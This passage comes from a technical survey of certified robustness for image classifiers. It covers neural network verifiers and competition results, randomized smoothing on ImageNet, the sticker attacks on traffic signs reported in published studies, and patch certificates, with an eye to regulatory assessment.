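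Early complete verifiers were slow. Katz and colleagues published one of the best known, Reluplex, in 2017. It expressed the network and the failure as constraints and searched for a solution. They tried it on 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with 300 ReLU units and five inputs. Some properties took days, and some runs never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three verifiers solved all 186 test problems for these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. But the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network, and sign classifiers have thousands of inputs instead of five.

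### The traffic-sign benchmark

Postovan and Erașcu's three networks are binarised, meaning nearly all their weights are either +1 or −1, and most units output only those two values. This saves memory and energy on a small computer in a car. The largest network takes up 226 kilobytes, compared with about 6,900 for the same design with ordinary numbers. Postovan and Erașcu trained all three on the German signs and chose the designs to be accurate and compact.

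| Picture size | Parameters | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1,775,264 | 96.45% | 88.17% | 81.50% |
| 48 × 48 | 905,120 | 95.28% | 87.78% | 83.90% |
| 30 × 30 | 1,005,584 | 81.54% | not reported | not reported |

The foreign results cover only classes that also exist in the German set, 23 for Belgium and 15 for China, so the drop in accuracy comes from distribution shift and not from unfamiliar classes.

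For each network they picked three test pictures at random and set five radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. This gave 45 problems, each with a time limit of eight minutes. They entered the problems in VNN-COMP, an annual contest in which the organisers run every verifier on rented machines of equal cost. The table shows the results for 2023 and 2026. A penalty means the verifier gave a wrong answer or claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one.

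| Year | Verifier | Proved | Refuted | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | α,β-CROWN | 0 | 39 | 3 |
| 2023 | NeuralSAT | 0 | 31 | 4 |
| 2023 | Marabou | 0 | 18 | 1 |
| 2023 | PyRAT | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| 2026 | Vibecheck | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| 2026 | PyRAT | 0 | 1 | 0 |

(The abstract of the 2023 paper gives 36 as the highest count for that year, apparently after subtracting the three penalties.)

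No verifier proved robustness in any case in either year. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems, 34 of them in less than six seconds each, and no verifier settled the other nine. The results seem to list the five radii for each picture from smallest to largest. If so, eight of the nine open problems have the smallest radius, a change of one step in each colour value, the ninth has a radius of 3, and every problem with a radius of 5 or more has a counterexample. A radius of 5 is smaller than the standard 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and few drivers would notice a change of that size.

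These results are more informative about the networks than about the verifiers. A classifier that reads 96% of German signs correctly can change its answer after a faint change to the picture, and a maker who ran the verifier would learn this within seconds. Nine pictures are too few to estimate how often this kind of error occurs.

The open cases are partly due to the binarised design. If the input to a ReLU lies between −0.01 and 0.01, its output lies between 0 and 0.01, so a small uncertainty stays small. A binarised unit with the same input may output either −1 or +1. A slight change in brightness can leave many units undecided, which makes the bounds in later layers too loose to be useful.

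Other researchers have had more success with simpler problems. In 2018, Narodytska and colleagues translated binarised networks into Boolean logic and verified medium-sized ones, but these had no convolutions (layers that apply the same small filter across the picture) and classified only black-and-white digits. Postovan and Erașcu knew of only one earlier verification study of German signs. It used parts of the dataset and networks of 70 to 1,300 units, also without convolutions.

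### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

Eleven teams entered 13 verifiers in VNN-COMP 2026, and α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, came second with 2,279 points. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) covers the previous contest, which had eight teams and included the same sign problems. In both years the best verifiers combined linear bounds with branch and bound and ran on graphics processors.

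The largest network in the contest was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. Its 18 problems covered changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole picture. α,β-CROWN proved all of them, 15 in under half a minute each and the other three in about 18 minutes each.

A network's size is thus a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The same verifier proved only 123 of 200 problems for two vision transformers (a newer type of image network) with about 70,000 parameters each, and none for sign networks with about a million. Difficulty depends on the type of unit, the radius and the training, so a maker who wants a proof can choose a suitable design in advance.

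One way to do this is certified training, in which the developer computes bounds during training and penalizes loose ones. One of the 2026 benchmarks used CIFAR-10 networks trained this way and ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Network | Radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
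| Wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Provable robustness greatly reduces accuracy. At 8/255, the standard network classifies only 57.19% of clean images correctly, against 93.6% for the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison, whose robustness is not proven. A car maker is unlikely to accept that loss for a certificate, although the loss might be smaller for road signs, which have simpler shapes than the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10.

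Time limits also affect the comparison. At 2/255 the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but if all its timed-out images were robust, its true figure would be 74.61%, higher than the standard network could reach. Running those 1,433 images one after another takes more than 16 days of computing without producing an answer.

Dolcetti and colleagues object that most verification research deals with simple network designs that do not reflect those in real use. They add that a network has to be verified only once, as long as it stays the same. Verification therefore suits a sign reader that the manufacturer freezes before approval better than one that receives a new network every month.

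### Mistakes by verifiers

Verifiers can have bugs. VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Because of this penalty, α,β-CROWN finished behind Marabou on the 2023 traffic sign benchmark, even though it found more than twice as many counterexamples. In the main track of 2026, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or faulty counterexample. NeuralSAT had 94 such errors, α,β-CROWN had one and Vibecheck had none.

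A reported proof is much harder to check than a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in a vision transformer benchmark, in about a second each, including 77 that α,β-CROWN could not settle within the 100-second limit. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. Its proofs may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly every picture with a known adversarial example, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.

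Another benchmark addresses this by hiding counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. A more thorough remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a separate program can check each step. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually. This would matter a good deal to regulators, because an assessor could rely on a small checking program instead of trusting the manufacturer's verifier.

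### When the network in the car is not the network in the proof

A correct proof about a network may not hold when the network runs in a car. Verifiers treat the network as a mathematical function computed with exact numbers, but the car's computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the precision and the order of its additions can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217 and rounds it down to 16,777,216. If the computer subtracts before adding 1, it gets 1.

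Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this effect into an attack. They took a network for handwritten digits that other researchers had trained to be robust, and added units that compute sums of this kind. Under certain conditions the sums come out differently and activate a backdoor that makes the network mislabel pictures. One version had an accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run on the same graphics processor and software both times, scored 0.11% on pictures given one at a time and 98.11% on pictures given in batches of ten.

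They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test pictures. Every configuration missed the backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest of the three that depend on the order of additions. All the verifiers caught the easiest of those three. The hardest never became active in any of the eight computing environments they tried, but they argue that a verifier should still find it, because users can rarely list every order in which their hardware might add numbers.

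Running the verifier with exact arithmetic would not help, because the car would still run the network with rounded arithmetic. Szász and colleagues therefore blame the difference between the mathematical network and the deployed one, not rounding errors inside the verifier.

The attack requires someone to tamper with the network, so it mainly concerns manufacturers that buy networks from suppliers they can't fully trust. If nobody has tampered with the network, the danger is greatest when the margin is close to zero, because a small numerical difference can then change the label. The competition's organisers have the same difficulty with borderline counterexamples. In 2026 they began to run each counterexample on a fixed version of the software, and they stopped letting one that works only within a tolerance of 0.0001 overrule another verifier's proof. They concede that no such rule can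 settle borderline cases for every computer.

Szász and colleagues mention two solutions. The first is for the manufacturer to fix the precision, rounding and order of every operation in the deployed system, and for the verifier to compute its bounds in exactly the same way. They show that interval bounds are then also valid for the deployed network. This seems more practical for a car, whose maker chooses the chip and the software, than for an app that runs on thousands of different phones. The second is fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and has a known maximum rounding error. Binarised networks have an advantage because sums of whole numbers are the same in any order. The 30 by 30 sign network has only binary parameters, though it is the least accurate of the three.

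### Counterexamples that an expert would accept

A refutation can be misleading too. If a handwritten 0 looks a little like a 6, a slight change may produce a picture that a person would also call a 6. The verifier reports a counterexample because the label changed, but many people would say the network made no mistake. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, call such cases false positives and try to count them.

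They ran α,β-CROWN on three networks for handwritten digits and three for CIFAR-10. In place of a human expert they used a panel of nine other networks for the digits and 13 for CIFAR-10, and accepted any label that about 30% of the panel chose. By this test, 190 of 3,320 counterexamples for digits were false positives, or 5.7%, and 75 of 2,231 for CIFAR-10, or 3.4%. (Their headline rates of 6.9% and 1.95% match only the first network in each group.)

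They also checked the results for one network of each kind by eye. The panel missed more false positives than it wrongly reported. The corrected counts of false positives were 79 of 695 for digits (about 11%) and 35 of 615 for CIFAR-10 (about 6%). The paper also gives 12.86% for digits, which does not match its own counts. In either case, most counterexamples were real errors.

Their remedy is to have the panel first list the acceptable labels for the original picture. The verifier then searches only for a changed picture whose label is not on the list. For the digit network that they had checked by eye, false positives fell to about 3%. The number of proofs rose only from 294 to 307 out of roughly 1,000 pictures, so ambiguous pictures were not the main reason this network failed.

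The new property is also weaker, and the panel may share the tested network's mistakes, since adversarial examples often fool several networks at once. If a blurred 30 looks enough like an 80 for the panel to accept both readings, Afzal and colleagues' property would allow the network to switch from one to the other, and a car relying on the network could speed up to 80 in a 30 zone. It would be safer for the sign reader to reject such a picture and wait for the next frame.

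## Large image classifiers: certificates from random noise

The leading exact verifier, α,β-CROWN, struggled with vision transformers of only 70,000 parameters, and many of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers are vision transformers with hundreds of millions of parameters. For networks of that size, researchers mostly use randomised smoothing, which requires no knowledge of how the network works internally. A program classifies many noisy copies of a picture and derives a statistical certificate from how often each label comes up.

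### From a vote to a radius

Lécuyer and colleagues were the first to certify an ImageNet classifier in this way, but their guarantee was looser than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest guarantee possible from the vote alone, and later researchers have mostly kept their procedure.

It starts with any classifier f, the base classifier. To make a noisy copy of a picture, the program adds a random number to every colour value, drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often over all possible noisy copies. Nobody can compute g exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it:

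1. It classifies 100 noisy copies and notes the most common label, A.
2. It classifies 100,000 fresh copies and counts how many get label A.
3. From the count it computes a lower limit p on the true probability of A, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, it returns A and the certified L2 radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstains.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, with a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 2.33 for p = 0.99. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get label A. The lower limit p is then 0.99, and R = 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. No change to the image with an L2 length below 1.16 can alter the label g returns. If p were 0.6, R would be about 0.13.

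### Why the guarantee holds

If an attacker shifts the picture by a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The vote shows only that f gives label A to at least a share p of the original cloud, so a proof must hold for the least favourable f consistent with this.

With two classes, Cohen and colleagues show that the least favourable f has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, with A on the near side and the other class beyond it. Only the noise along the direction of the shift then matters, and it follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For a share p of the cloud to fall on the near side, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the original picture. The shift moves the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by d, so A's share falls to

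Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z. This stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is R. In the example, a shift of 0.5 would still leave A with about 91% of the vote. With more than two classes, the program treats all the rivals as one class with probability 1 − p, which can only make the radius smaller.

The proof requires no assumptions about f, so it applies to a network of any size or design, and to a commercial program that an assessor can query but not inspect.

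### What limits the radius, and what it covers

Even if all 100,000 copies get label A, the radius R cannot exceed about 3.8σ. If the true probability of A is p, the chance of a unanimous vote is p to the power of 100,000. This falls to 0.1% at p ≈ 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8. The reasoning is the same as for the 3/n rule, with a stricter level of confidence. More copies help very little, since a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 copies and a radius of 5σ about 24 million. A much larger radius requires more noise.

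The certified changes are small. A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so an L2 radius of 0.5, spread evenly, lets each change by 0.5/√150,528, or about a third of a grey level on the 0 to 255 scale. Stored pictures hold only whole levels, so within this radius an attacker could change about one value in nine by one level, or a single value by 127 levels. An L2 certificate would need a radius of about 6.1 to cover the whole L-infinity ball of radius 4/255 that researchers usually use for ImageNet.

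### ImageNet results since 2019

A network trained only on clean photographs does badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues added noise to their training pictures. On 500 ImageNet test pictures, they reached 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0.

In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, which keeps an ordinary classifier and puts a denoiser, a network that removes noise from pictures, in front of it. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as f. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) made the method competitive by using a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, so they are well trained for this task. Carlini and colleagues combined a published diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a published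 classifier of 305 million. Without further training, they certified 71.1% of pictures at radius 0.5, up from the previous best of 57%.

They ran the denoiser only once per copy. An image generator runs it hundreds of times, but each step adds invented detail, and the classifier may then recognise something that was not in the original. Under heavy noise, even a single pass can invent content, which may be why their certified accuracy at radius 3.0 was 13.1%, below the 23.4% of an older method. Part of their gain came from a stronger classifier. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 63.0% to 55.7% when they used a smaller one trained only on that dataset.

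*DensePure* (2022) used the same two networks but took a vote over several denoised versions of each noisy copy, and reported 77.8% at radius 0.5.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) appears to report the highest ImageNet figures from 2025 and 2026. The denoiser's output differs slightly from a real photograph, which is a distribution shift inside the system. Hedayatnia and colleagues searched for noise that made this difference most harmful and trained the classifier on the resulting images. In the table, the number in brackets is the accuracy on unaltered pictures at the same noise level.

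| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise, 2019 | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 19% (44%) | 12% (44%) |
| Diffusion denoiser, 2022 | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |
| Repeated denoising, 2022 | 77.8% (84.0%) | 67.0% (80.2%) | 42.2% (67.8%) | 25.8% (67.8%) |
| Training on the worst noise, 2025 | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 40% (68%) | 29% (68%) |

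(For radius 2.0, the 2019 paper prints an accuracy of 57% and a σ of 0.5, but that much noise cannot certify a radius above 1.9. The 44% is from Carlini and colleagues.)

Hedayatnia and colleagues call their results a new state of the art, but *DensePure* has higher figures at three of these four radii. Hedayatnia's team tested only 100 pictures, so sampling error alone could move the 74% by about nine points either way. Their classifier was smaller than the one from 2022, and they beat the method of Carlini and colleagues at every radius on the same 100 pictures. Still, these figures give little evidence that certified accuracy on ImageNet has risen much since late 2022.

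### Certified training and guarantees without sampling

Some developers use certified training, which aims to make a network's robustness easy to prove. In its most common form, the program computes interval bounds on the class scores for each training picture. It then adjusts the weights as if the network had given the right class its lowest possible score and the other classes their highest.

These interval bounds are the loosest in use. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) points out that they fail to certify networks trained in the ordinary way, yet training with them has given the best results. This training shrinks large weights and switches units off, because large weights and active units widen the bounds. A network with fewer active units is less able to tell classes apart, which probably explains part of the accuracy loss in VNN-COMP's CIFAR-10 networks.

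Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, compared the main methods under equal conditions, because earlier researchers had often tuned their settings poorly. They found that certified networks do have fewer active units, and that different certified networks make many of the same mistakes, so a provider who installed two as backups for each other would gain less redundancy than expected. The method also remains limited to small images. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tests only on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

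Another approach works on full ImageNet. If changing a picture by some distance changes a score by at most K times that distance, where K is called a Lipschitz constant, a margin of m guarantees a radius of m/K. The constants of successive layers multiply, so K soon becomes too large to be useful unless each layer's constant is close to 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks of up to two billion parameters from operations that never increase distances. A single run gives a certificate with no statistical error. The paper certifies 22.4% of ImageNet pictures at radius 1.0, up from 14.2% for the earlier network in its comparison, but accuracy on unaltered pictures is only 41.0%.

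Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) combined such layers with random noise in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*. They report 55.6% at radius 0.5 and 72.3% on unaltered pictures, but their comparison leaves out diffusion denoisers. Their proof gives each block of layers a constant of at most 2 and states the same limit for a whole stack of blocks, but by the multiplication rule the constant for two blocks could reach 4.

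### The cost in computing

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture on a single NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that the full validation set of 50,000 pictures would take more than 1,500 hours at that rate. Diffusion models make each run slower. A provider could accept these running times for a one-off test before sale.

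But the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the deployed product also has to classify each picture by a vote over noisy copies. If it needs only a label and no certified radius, 100 copies are enough. This took 0.15 seconds per picture in 2019, and a car at 100 km/h travels about four metres in that time. The classifier abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also cause abstentions by making a change inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to even. The classifier then doesn't give a wrong label, but a face recognition gate that keeps abstaining is of little use.

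Several teams have tried to avoid the sampling. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote from the clean picture, and use a set of calibration pictures to work out how far to lower its estimates. One run of this network then replaces up to 10,000 runs of the classifier, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of the result with sampling. The guarantee is weaker, however, because it holds with high probability only for pictures from the same source as the calibration set, and adversarial pictures do not come from that source. The smoothed classifier would keep its answer under attack, but the product returns the second network's answer, which an attack might change.

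Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, approximate how noise passes through the network and report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. Their confidence limit covers the sampling error in the approximate model but not the difference between that model and the real vote, so a cautious assessor would not treat the result as equal to a certificate from full sampling.

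### The chance of a false certificate

Each certificate from full sampling has up to a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius. A car that certified 200 signs a day would therefore produce at most one such error every five days on average. The error would lead to a misread sign only if somebody also attacked that picture with a change that exploits it.

This chance comes from the program's random numbers, not from the choice of pictures, so it applies equally to rare signs and to pictures from a new country. Lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest possible radius only slightly, from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ. A more practical danger is that a provider repeats the procedure until it gives a good result, since the stated confidence applies to a single run. An assessor could prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance.

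### The loss of accuracy

The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used gets 88.6% of ImageNet pictures right on its own, but accuracy in the smoothed system fell to 82.8% with σ = 0.25, 77.1% with σ = 0.5 and 60.0% with σ = 1.0. Noise removes fine detail first, and no denoiser can recover it. This would matter most for classifiers that depend on small features, such as the digits on a distant speed limit sign.

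Larger images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels carry similar information and the noise partly averages out. Cohen and colleagues count this as an advantage of the method, but the gain is smaller than it seems because a larger image also needs a larger certified radius to cover the same visible change. If an image has four times as many pixels in each direction, that change has four times the L2 length.

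Networks with small Lipschitz constants show a similar trade-off between accuracy and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues list one of their own networks with 85.0% accuracy and 43.3% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 108/255, and an older network with lower accuracy (71.6%) but higher certified accuracy (49.0%) at the same radius.

### Accuracy and robustness in the same article

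Article 15 requires an appropriate level of both accuracy and robustness but does not rank them, so it gives no basis for choosing between those two CIFAR-10 networks. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) describes a high level of both as rarely possible. That is true when a developer only increases the noise in a given system, but between 2019 and 2022 better methods raised accuracy and certified accuracy together. A provider who blames the trade-off for a poor result should have to show that no available method would have improved both, particularly because the Act refers to the state of the art.

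Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. Take the classifier with 88.6% accuracy and the smoothed version with 82.8%, and assume that every attack within radius 0.5 defeats the first. (Carlini and colleagues say that undefended classifiers often drop to nearly 0%.) The smoothed version gets at least 71.1% right under the same attacks. If a share q of pictures is under attack, the smoothed version is certain to be more accurate overall once

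0.711q > 0.058(1 − q),

which means q above about 7.5%. Hardly any road signs are under attack, so a car maker who looked only at average accuracy would choose the ordinary classifier. At a gate that checks faces, attacks may be just as rare overall but common among the people the gate is meant to stop. Errors also differ in how much harm they do, which the calculation ignores. Tamponi and colleagues argue for robustness standards that depend on context, and this is a good example of why one fixed exchange rate would not work.

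The disclosure rules may discourage smoothing. A provider who adopts it has to declare 82.8% accuracy in the instructions for use, while a competitor with the undefended network can declare 88.6%. The buyer would have to understand the robustness figures to see the benefit of the less accurate system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 15 into a list of questions for providers, including whether the deployer can understand the documentation on accuracy. Few hospitals or police forces could interpret "71.1% certified at an L2 radius of 0.5" without being told that this radius is about a third of a grey level per colour value.

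*Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) warns that certified accuracy can also mislead on its own when one class is very common, because a classifier that always gives the same answer is stable at every radius. If 95% of scans in a screening programme were healthy, a classifier that called every scan healthy would have 95% accuracy and 95% certified accuracy at any radius, but would miss every tumour. Regulators would need both figures for each class.

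A provider could also run both classifiers and refer a picture to a person whenever they disagree. An attack within the certified radius cannot change the smoothed classifier's label, so the system would either give that label or refer the picture. Given the difference in accuracy, the two would disagree on at least 58 of every 1,000 ordinary pictures. A radiology department might accept that many referrals, but a car cannot refer a road sign to a person in the time available.

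## Stickers, rotation and weather: guarantees against physical changes on the road

The certificates based on random noise cover changes too faint to see. But an attacker on the road has to alter the sign itself, enough for a camera to detect the change from many distances and angles.

### The altered stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, showed that a few black and white stickers can be enough. They assumed that the attacker knows the network, and searched for a sticker pattern that would make it read a stop sign as a speed limit. The search minimised the sum of three terms:

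- the size of the pattern, counted only inside a mask that marks where stickers may go
- a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce
- the network's average error, measured against the label the attacker wants, over many pictures of the sign

The last term makes the pattern work in the physical world. The pictures included photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and artificially cropped and brightened versions. In each picture, the program distorted the pattern in the same way as the sign. To decide where to place the mask, Eykholt and colleagues first let the pattern spread over the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels. This showed where the network was most sensitive, and they put graffiti-like shapes there.

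They attacked two classifiers they had built. In the laboratory they photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the road test they filmed it with a phone from a car moving at up to 32 km/h and classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the network gave the label the attacker wanted.

| Network | Test accuracy | Attacker's label | Laboratory | Moving car |
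|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 American signs | 91% | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| German signs, with American stop signs added | 95.7% | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

They cropped every picture by hand so that the sign was in the position the attack was designed for. With partly random cropping, the success rates fell to 70% and 60%, although the networks still gave the sign some wrong label in at least 90% of cases.

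### Commercial cars

*Robust Physical-World Attacks* left open whether stickers would work on a network the attacker cannot inspect. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States.

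They rebuilt three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt's team, to try to hide a sign from the car altogether. They optimised the stickers on two public networks and tested them on cars whose software they could not inspect. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph limits, including one that recognised both. This gave 30 combinations of attack, public network, car and sign, and they made three drives for each.

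In 28 combinations, the car displayed the right sign every time. In the other two, both on the same car, the stickers hid the stop sign every time. The attacks' overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% against unseen networks in the original papers. But the car that failed was more vulnerable than the research models. Stickers made with the 2017 method hid the stop sign in all three runs, although the method's original success rate on unseen networks was only 18.9%.

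Wang and colleagues think that memory explains much of the difference. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one second, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars had kept the sign in memory. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work whenever the car could detect the sign, while an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign has to work only once. Suppose the approach has five stretches, and an attack works in each independently with probability 0.5. A hiding attack then succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and an attack that creates a phantom sign succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

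When they measured the 2017 attack in this way on a network the attacker knew, its success rate averaged 56.8% per frame but was only 6.6% for the whole approach, mainly because it worked in just 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. The calculation assumes that success in one stretch of the approach is independent of success in the others. The true figure could be higher, because the same stickers stay on the sign throughout and successes may occur together.

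Memory cannot be the whole explanation either, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks that the team tried, and the car that failed has memory. The team also ran the tests at 8 km/h for safety. At that speed a car takes more than 20 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with less than four seconds at 50 km/h, so the test cars had far more chances to detect the sign than they would on the road.

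For a car with memory, a manufacturer may only need to prove a guarantee over one stretch of the approach to show that the car won't miss a sign. To rule out phantom signs, the guarantee has to hold for every frame and start from pictures of walls, trees and billboards, where the correct answer is "no sign". Test images of traffic signs don't include such pictures.

### Why a norm ball fits neither a sticker nor a rotation

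A black sticker on a white letter changes some pixel values by almost the full range from 0 to 255. An L-infinity ball large enough to include this change also includes changes that large to every other pixel. At a radius of 128 steps, the ball around any picture contains the same uniform grey picture. A classifier can give it only one label, so the classifier cannot be robust at this radius on pictures of both a stop sign and a speed limit sign.

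Guarantees based on L2 distance are also too small to cover the changes a sticker can make. A sticker of 32 by 32 pixels covers about 2% of a 224 by 224 picture and contains 3,072 colour values. If it changes each value by half the range, the L2 distance is 0.5 × √3,072, or about 28. The largest radius in the ImageNet results from random noise was 3.

Rotation changes nearly all the pixels. Turning a 224 by 224 picture by two degrees moves a pixel near its edge by about four pixels, and some values jump from light to dark wherever a white border meets dark trees. In *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018) brightened a handwritten digit, which stayed perfectly legible, and measured its distance from the original as 17.16. A version covered in random noise was much harder to read but only 16.02 away. Any ball around the original that includes the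 brightened digit therefore also includes the noisy one.

A better perturbation set is modeled on the physical change. For a sticker, it contains every picture that matches the original outside one small region. For a rotation, it contains the pictures computed by rotating the original by each angle in a range. The rotation set is far smaller than a norm ball because the angle alone determines each picture.

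### Certificates against any patch

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) provides the best-known patch certificate. The certificate holds for a square patch up to a chosen size, anywhere in the picture and with any content. The method places blank masks over parts of the picture until one of them hides the patch.

The program needs a set of masks such that at least one hides the patch completely, wherever it is. If a mask is m pixels wide and its neighbour starts s pixels further on, the pair leaves no gap for a patch of width p as long as

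m ≥ p + s − 1.

For a patch 32 pixels wide on a 224 by 224 picture, six positions in each direction give s = 33 and m = 64. That makes 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the picture. The classifier then works in two rounds:

1. It labels the 36 masked copies. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each copy with a minority label and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. If all 36 results match the copy's own label, it returns that label. If no minority label passes, it returns the majority label.

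To certify a test image, a developer applies every pair of masks to the clean image and checks the network's label each time. There are 666 pairs, counting each mask paired with itself. If every label is correct, no patch of the stated size can change the final answer.

The proof covers each way the program can return a label. If all 36 copies agree in the first round, their label must be right, because one of the masks hides the patch. A wrong minority label cannot pass the second round, because one of the second-round masks hides the patch and restores the right label. If the right label is in the minority, the copy whose first mask hides the patch will pass, because the patch is already hidden when each second-round mask is applied.

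With a vision transformer that gets 84.8% of ImageNet pictures right on its own, Xiang and colleagues obtained these results:

| Patch | Share of picture | Accuracy on clean pictures | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| Square | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| Square | 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | 8% | over 80% | 46.1% |
| 112 × 112 pixels | 25% | over 80% | 20.5% |

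For small patches, *PatchCleanser*'s guarantee lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, far less than smoothing with noise does. The best earlier method had a certified accuracy of 26.0% against a patch covering 2% of the picture, and a clean accuracy of 54.6%. On CIFAR-10, which has few classes, as a sign benchmark does, *PatchCleanser*'s certified accuracy was 89.1% against a 2.4% patch. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still describes *PatchCleanser* as the state of the art for classifiers that return a single label.

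The program is slow. With 36 masks, it took 0.67 seconds per ImageNet picture, and a car at 100 km/h travels about 19 metres in that time. A version with fewer masks took 0.08 seconds but certified only 44.3% of pictures. Running the masked copies on several processors at once would shorten the time.

Real stickers can also come in other shapes, and there can be more than one. On 500 pictures, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the picture to 49.8% against any rectangle of the same area. It was 63.2% against one 2% square and 45.8% against two 1% squares. The 2017 attack used several stickers, which could easily cover more than 2% of a tightly cropped picture of a sign. Eykholt's team also fooled the American-sign network every time with a printed poster over the whole sign. No patch certificate can cover that attack, because a mask that hides the poster also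 hides the sign.

A developer can issue these certificates only for labelled pictures known to be clean. Signs on the road may already carry a patch, so the car's software cannot determine which of them the guarantee covers.

### Rotation, scaling and contrast

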